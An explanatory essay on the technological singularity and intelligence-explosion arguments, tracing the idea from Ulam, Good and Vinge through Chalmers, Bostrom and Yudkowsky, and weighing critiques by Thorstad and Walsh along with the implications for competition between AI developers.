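# The technological singularity as a forecast, and its effect on AI races

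## What is a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast and too deeply for people to foresee what follows. The argument for it is that designing AI is intellectual work, so once AI can do that work as well as people can, it can design its own successors, which can design theirs in turn. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they call the burst of progress it might set off an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether the process would keep accelerating and, if it did, how much of the world would change.

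### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The function 1/*x*, for example, has one at zero, and it grows past every finite limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied it to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print them as von Neumann's own. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

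I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Most later authors quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that quotations of the passage often leave out. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested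 that the machine would be worth a million times as much. But he conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could instead do harm on that scale.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's idea with Ulam's word. In an interview reproduced in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, he dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982; a short magazine piece followed in January 1983. His interest was partly professional, since novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly kept reaching a future they could not picture. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He cared about the arrival of minds greater than human ones, whether through AI, computer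 networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word and changed its emphasis. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this to a general tendency of technology to speed up, and expected people to come through the change by merging with their machines. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats that the word is a metaphor and keeps his date of about 2045.

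### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 the term "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that each technological advance speeds up later ones. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The strong form of this view adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new technologies will arrive.

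Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and the school argues that a future shaped by better brains would differ in kind. The strong form of the argument is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do, just as a person can't predict where a chess program will move without playing as well as the program does.

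The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good and from Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce more intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

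The moderate forms of these ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that the future beyond that point is predictable and that progress does not suddenly speed up when machines take over the research. The ideas also need different evidence. A century of falling computing prices supports accelerating change but does not settle whether AI can improve AI.

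Even people who agree on the idea of an explosion use the word for different shapes of growth. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), contrasts exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, as in 2^*t*, doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth, as in 1/(1 − *t*), doubles at ever shorter intervals. Its value is 1 at *t* = 0, 2 at *t* = ½, 4 at *t* = ¾ and 8 at *t* = ⅞, and it passes every finite number before *t* = 1. Only hyperbolic growth has a mathematical singularity, but Walsh, who doubts the forecast, takes the technological singularity to mean exponential growth in machine intelligence. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. No physical machine can do that, so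 in their sense the term describes how an equation behaves if nothing interrupts the growth. Most writers use the term more loosely, for very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

### How developers build AI and measure it

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures how far off the model's guess was (the "loss"), and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers a program can check.

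All of this uses computing power, or "compute", mostly on specialised chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, use some of it to train models and some to run finished ones (inference). Much of the rest is experimental compute, which they use to test research ideas before trying them in a full training run.

An AI model's algorithms are its design and the procedure that trains it. Better algorithms need less computing power to reach the same ability, and algorithmic efficiency measures how little they need. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or a doubling of efficiency about every nine months. The figure matters here because algorithms are the part of the process that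 AI researchers, human or artificial, can improve without buying new chips.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a finished model can do. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. Another common measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. Salvaggio stresses that these tools are biased towards tasks with answers that a computer can mark. A model's scores may therefore rise quickly while it improves slowly at work that nobody knows how to mark.

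### Four claims of rising strength

With these terms in hand, the forecast breaks into four claims:

1. AI automates AI research: it does the work of human AI researchers, in part or in full.
2. Progress then accelerates without outside help. It keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.
3. Capability rises by orders of magnitude, that is, tenfold and then tenfold again, within months or a few years.
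4. The economy and the balance of power change at the same speed.

People often argue for one of these and conclude another. Salvaggio reports that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. This is evidence of automation in only one part of research. Code is easy to check, and Salvaggio argues that progress in coding may not carry over to the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

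Even if AI does all the research, progress may not accelerate. Suppose that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI can do in a month. If the next doubling requires three times as much research as the last one, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. If it requires only one and a half times as much, it will take three quarters of the time, and progress will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good for going straight from machines that design machines to an intelligence explosion, without considering that ideas might become harder to find. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, they put the gain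 per point at about 9%, which is below that threshold but has been increasing.

What counts as "outside help" depends on how much of AI production is treated as part of the system. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it also builds more of them. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, and Forethought expects AI to automate this loop first. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, the wider loops might still accelerate, but more slowly.

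Acceleration may be too gentle to matter much. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, takes ten years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same gain takes about six and a half years. If each takes half as long as the one before, it takes just under two. Both of the quicker cases are self-sustaining acceleration, but only the last looks like an explosion. The acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the loop to change as it runs, so growth may speed up for a while and then slow. The choice of scale matters too. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Claims about orders of magnitude mean little unless it is clear which quantity is growing, since a thousandfold gain in algorithmic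 efficiency is not a thousandfold gain in what a model can do.

A large jump in AI capability might leave much of the world unchanged for some time. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI could improve rapidly in the narrow kind alone. Even if AI had broad capabilities, laws and politics could limit their use. AI could also have large effects without an intelligence explosion. Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and to change work and war, with much of the improvement coming from painful work by human programmers.

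### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is the pace at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast or "hard" takeoff takes days or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Takeoff speed is separate from the date takeoff begins, and people hold every combination of views on the two. Vinge thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Yudkowsky has long argued for a sudden leap within a single project. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a well-known debate, expects a more gradual process spread over many organisations. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff does not strictly need self-improvement, since human researchers might stumble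 on one very large advance. Estimates of takeoff speed are hard to compare because some measure from when AI can automate AI research and others from when it can do nearly all human work.

### Why rivals care

The four claims imply very different rewards for competing companies and states. If AI only automates research, a developer that is six months ahead can do research faster and more cheaply, but its competitors can catch up by buying or copying the technology. If capability rises by orders of magnitude within those six months, and power grows just as fast, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the dangers a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI and new weapons such as drone swarms, and warns that there would be little time to respond. Vinge argued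 in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

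## Why might AI that designs better AI produce an explosion?

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good added that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that claim requires more than his definition.

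The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can build a machine more intelligent than itself. If greater intelligence makes the new machine a better designer too, it can build a successor that surpasses it, and so on without end.

However, machine intelligence could keep rising forever without getting far above its starting point. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by 10%, the next by 5%, and the one after by 2.5%, with each gain half the size of the last. No machine would ever be more than about 21% above the original designer. Or each gain might stay at 10% but take twice as long as the one before, and progress would become very slow.

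Good's argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that each improvement in the designer leads to another that is large enough, and comes soon enough, to keep the process going. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because machines would design its successors, he declined to guess how they would work, which left open how hard the later steps would be.

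### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
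3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will arrive before too long. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion, roughly meaning that nothing gets in the way. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after", within decades. He chose these spans to be more cautious than most believers in a singularity. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, so his argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious or "really" understand anything.

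Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Someone who rejects both arguments has to hold that the mind depends on something no machine can reproduce, or that evolution had extraordinary luck. Chalmers doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, but he sees little evidence for either view.

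The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning is a much better candidate because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers now build their models by machine learning, so this premise looks stronger for today's AI than for the emulated brains Chalmers also considered.

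The third premise describes the explosion. To support it, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. That would take about half a century at one generation a year, or about four years at one a month. The thesis sets the growth per generation but not how long a generation takes. To explain the speed, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

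Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, over the limited number of generations needed to reach superintelligence. But he offers little direct evidence for it. His main example is Alan Turing, whose design ability he considers only a relatively small amount above an average person's. Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Chalmers had called the thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

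Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. It applies to any ability that helps its possessor build systems with more of the same ability, which plausibly includes programming. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will rise with it only if they correlate with programming ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and calls the extent of these correlations an open question.

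The phrase "absent defeaters" excludes only things that stop people or machines from using a capacity they have. Diminishing returns would not count as a defeater, because then the capacity would be missing and the premise false. Defeaters include circumstances, such as a global war or an energy shortage, and motives. People might lose interest in building AI+ or ban it, and AI+ systems might see no advantage in creating their own replacements. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not attempt one, because it would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

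### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of returns into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence (*I*). Intelligence therefore grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

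If a human team supplies all the effort, and neither *O* nor *R* changes, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. That rate changes when the machine does a growing share of the work on itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that the machine does all of the work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Then, in suitable units, *O* = *I*.

**If recalcitrance is constant**, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*. Its solution is exponential growth, *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*R*), where *I*₀ is the starting level. When intelligence doubles, the machine improves twice as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes as long as the last one.

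**Falling recalcitrance.** If improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent, so that *R* = 1/*I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*². Its solution is hyperbolic growth, *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *I*₀*t*). Doubling the machine's intelligence doubles the effort and halves the difficulty, so the machine improves four times as fast. The next doubling is twice as large a gain, so it takes half as long as the last. Because the times keep halving, they add up to a finite total, and *I* goes to infinity at *t* = 1/*I*₀.

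In Bostrom's own example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Those figures follow if outside researchers contribute a fixed effort *c*, so that d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*c* + *I*), and the clock starts when the machine's contribution equals theirs. With a value of *c* that fits the figures, the outsiders alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, while adding the machine's own growing effort takes it to infinity in the same time.

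The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort that each unit of improvement requires. Whether it predicts an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, for instance, it would cancel out the machine's growing effort, and intelligence would grow linearly.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low around the human level. A new human-level AI might have a lot of unused computing power to expand into, and whole libraries to read at high speed. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers would probably have used up these resources before reaching human level, and that each offers only a one-off gain. They were right about the libraries, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start. That weakens the case for a sudden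 jump at human level, but it does not show how recalcitrance will change afterwards.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as a form of investment. An AI can use its thinking to improve its own algorithms or obtain more hardware, which lets it do more thinking. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asks whether it is high enough to keep the process going.

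He illustrates the question with the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

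The delay before reinvestment matters as much as the size of the return. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded for a year, comes to about 6,300-fold, far more than a single hundredfold gain that takes a year. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to prefer quick investments, such as rewriting its software or renting more computers, to slow ones such as building chip factories.

He sketches three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so a million copies of John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough for growth to continue, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, roughly as Robin Hanson expects. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are high and reinvestment is fast.

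Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection made these gains blindly and at a fairly steady pace, so brains do not seem to have become much harder to improve along the way. A mind trying to make similar gains by improving itself would get stuck if it were too weak to make useful changes. If it were strong enough, each gain would help it make the next, and it would improve faster and faster. Yudkowsky expects few minds to fall between these two outcomes.

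Yudkowsky adds that farming, science and computers all came from brains of essentially the same design. People could reinvest the proceeds in tools and schools but never in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could invest in the equivalent for itself. Human brains also leave plenty of room for improvement. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He sees no reason why the difficulty of improving a mind should rise sharply just above the human level.

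The fossil evidence is limited because it comes from one lineage. Yudkowsky also accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so equal stretches of time may involve increasing amounts of selection. Some of his other historical cases suggest diminishing returns. A given chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially while, he suspects, yearly progress in many fields has stayed about the same. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases, and that researchers need to model what each kind of investment yields. He is confident that returns are large, but he treats measuring them as an open problem.

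### Many copies, thinking fast

AI could multiply the amount of research even if each new model were no cleverer than the last. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, without training each one separately. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff discussed a growing population of artificial researchers in 1985, and Chalmers calls the idea a "population explosion". Forethought's modern version of the argument is that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

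Suppose a developer can run 10,000 copies of a model that does research as well as a good human researcher, and each copy works at ten times human speed. In one year they do 100,000 researcher-years of work. But extra copies can't always substitute for speed, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the internal combustion engine at the same time. Where every step depends on the last, the 9,999 extra copies help very little, while the tenfold speed still gives ten years of progress in one.

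Human groups make poor use of their numbers. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team", with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played much better than its best individual members could, but still lost. Yudkowsky argues that machine intelligences would combine their efforts more efficiently.

Yudkowsky infers that thought could physically run at least a million times faster than it does in people, because brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. At that rate, a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and a span as long as that from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass for it in under 21 hours. This is an estimate of what physics allows, not a prediction of how fast any particular AI will think.

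Gains in speed can also compound. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that the researchers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. It could happen without any gain in intelligence, although gains in speed and intelligence would reinforce each other. Physical limits would keep speeds finite, but he thinks those limits are probably far above the human level.

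By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to contribute much, because new chip factories take too long to build. He thought better algorithms would matter more. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a shortage of new chips would not prevent an explosion if the software loop were strong enough by itself.

Even very fast researchers may have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the speed of every astronomer might just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he also points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that most fields are limited by their researchers rather than their equipment. By that test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because developers keep their computers running through the night.

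### Which premises need evidence?

Some of the argument is pure logic. An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, designs machines better than any person can. If every generation improves on the last by at least a fixed percentage, some generation will pass any given level. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises in the way Bostrom supposes, intelligence goes to infinity in his equation. No experiment could refute these statements, but none of them shows that real AI will behave this way.

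Whether AI can match human researchers is an empirical question, and the evidence has to cover the whole job, including choosing questions and judging which results to believe. To support Chalmers's second premise, developers would also have to keep finding improvements after their systems matched the best human researchers.

The proportionality thesis, falling recalcitrance and a *k* above 1 all make the same kind of assumption about the returns to improving AI. Testing it means measuring, over many generations of AI, how much more research each new system can do and how much more research the next improvement requires. A few years of fast progress are not enough, because growth that will soon slow can look the same as growth that will keep accelerating.

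The argument from copies and speed also needs experiments. A developer could double the number of automated researchers on a project, or double their speed, while holding computing power for experiments fixed, and compare the results. Testing Chalmers's correlations would require checking whether systems that improve at programming improve as much at science, persuasion or war. Evidence about defeaters has to come largely from how governments and companies behave, since, as Chalmers points out, nothing internal to AI can rule out a war or a ban.

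## What do critics say is wrong with the argument?

Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on the returns to improving AI staying high for many generations of systems. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks they give very little reason to believe this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that AI might come close to the human level, but he disputes what they expect to happen after that.

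### What the hypothesis claims

Thorstad borrows his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology. It is the claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI, and it keeps growing until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

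Exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an explosion, including Bostrom's, therefore use hyperbolic growth. That growth would also have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

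A critic who refutes hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, has not ruled out accelerating growth. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. He shows that growth reaches infinity only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

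### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad's first of five reasons for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Believers therefore need to show more than that an intelligence explosion is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest one. Until they give strong reasons to expect an explosion, he thinks people should assign the hypothesis a low probability.

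Some of Thorstad's critics deny that the claim is extraordinary. The world economy grows far faster now than it did a thousand years ago, so they regard further acceleration as the continuation of a long trend. Thorstad answers that the fastest sustained growth ever observed is exponential. In his view, the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, and the growth rate did not rise within any of them. Both descriptions fit much the same history, since a series of jumps to faster growth looks like acceleration over a long enough period. In any case, a trend in economic output is only indirect evidence about machine intelligence.

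The principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound, but it only sets how much evidence believers need and is not itself evidence against them. Someone who finds an intelligence explosion improbable because ideas get harder to find, and then also demands extraordinary evidence because it is improbable, has counted the same doubt twice.

### Falling returns and the main reply

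Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014 (Moore's law), but only because the industry was putting in eighteen times as much research effort by the end.

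Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might have better memories than human ones and be less specialised, but he argues that they will also run out of easy discoveries, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

The main reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but progress still accelerates if research effort grows faster than the difficulty does. In Thorstad's own example, research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 14% more work than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and doubling the capacity had doubled the research they did, their effort would have risen by 100% each time the difficulty rose by 14%. Each doubling would then have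 taken a little under 60% as long as the last.

Thorstad replies that he never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of five reasons, and he asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. This describes his paper accurately, but it also means that diminishing returns alone leave the matter open until someone compares the two rates.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

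A process can't go faster than its slowest essential part allows. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can be sped up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. He expects similar obstacles in AI research, which depends on mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. If one of these steps is hard to speed up, it could delay everything else.

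A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, fitting a decade of progress into a year, but progress would accelerate no further. Once the slow tenth takes up nearly all the time, speeding up the other nine-tenths achieves almost nothing. Believers therefore need AI to remove bottlenecks as they appear, or the bottlenecks to slow progress only after a great deal has already happened. Which of these is realistic depends on what the bottlenecks in AI research are.

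Another objection is that physics limits growth. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Few believers dispute that growth must eventually slow. Chalmers answered that the limits are probably far above the human level, and Thorstad's examples don't show otherwise. The examples also concern chips, and the software loop can run without better chips. Thorstad suggests that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable. Algorithms have become more efficient since 2019, so those of a few years ago were probably not close to the limit, but these gains don't show how much further algorithms can improve.

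### Does more computing power buy more intelligence?

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling had improved only linearly while computing power had grown exponentially. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what "intelligent" means.

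Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on how it is measured. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a player's rating rises by 400 points a decade, its growth is linear, but the player's odds against an opponent whose rating stays the same grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invites believers in the singularity to propose a better measure, but chess ratings converted into odds would hardly satisfy him, because winning more games is not the same as designing better machines.

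Some defenders therefore measure the amount of research done instead of intelligence. They assume, as in the chip example above, that doubling the computing power doubles the research because twice as many copies of a model can run. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson of Forethought rely on something close to this assumption in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics.

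In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that running two copies of an AI is unlike hiring two researchers, because people bring different training and ideas. One of the authors replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of her would bring no new ideas, but they could retrain and specialise. A laboratory that hired ordinary engineers instead would soon run out of the best candidates and have to settle for weaker ones. The critic accepted that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. Neither side had experimental evidence. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, agrees with the critic and predicts that developers who put more agents on a problem will get more repetition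 and waste.

### The cases made by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's argument, one of the two best-known philosophical arguments. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation and that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the machines would need design ability too, and it is doubtful that Turing's machines had any. Today's models can write software, which narrows that gap, but the example still doesn't show what happens after many generations of machines.

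Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that each further unit of intelligence would take little effort. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but too weak. People could speed up an emulated brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on better hardware, but he argues that none of these need lead to superintelligence. On reading, for example, he notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has not made people superintelligent. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be enough, or that an AI might cross some threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself quickly. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the singularity hypothesis.

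Thorstad also rejects the history behind Bostrom's equation. Bostrom imagined a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant human effort, which he called roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. If so, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) falls as fast as intelligence rises, and the equation gives hyperbolic growth. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold, and that doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

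The eighteenfold figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because it measures the effort per doubling of chip capacity, while recalcitrance is the effort per unit of intelligence. Chip capacity grew more than two-million-fold over those years. If capacity counted as intelligence, the effort per unit would have fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, and Bostrom would be nearly right. If intelligence instead rises by the same amount each time capacity doubles, the effort per unit rose eighteenfold, and Thorstad is right. Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on his claim about how slowly intelligence grows with computing power.

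### Walsh's objections

Walsh, a computer scientist, wrote his paper before large language models existed. Some of his objections have aged better than others.

Walsh argues that speed cannot make up for a lack of intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good answer to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. It does not address the argument from copies and speed, which starts with a system that can already do research.

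Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special tipping point, since it is only one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards. The usual answer is that people are the only animals that design AI, so a machine that matched them could take over the work. Walsh calls this circular, because it assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process. He is right that nothing guarantees this. But the argument only requires some level of ability at which AI can keep improving AI, and that need not be the human level.

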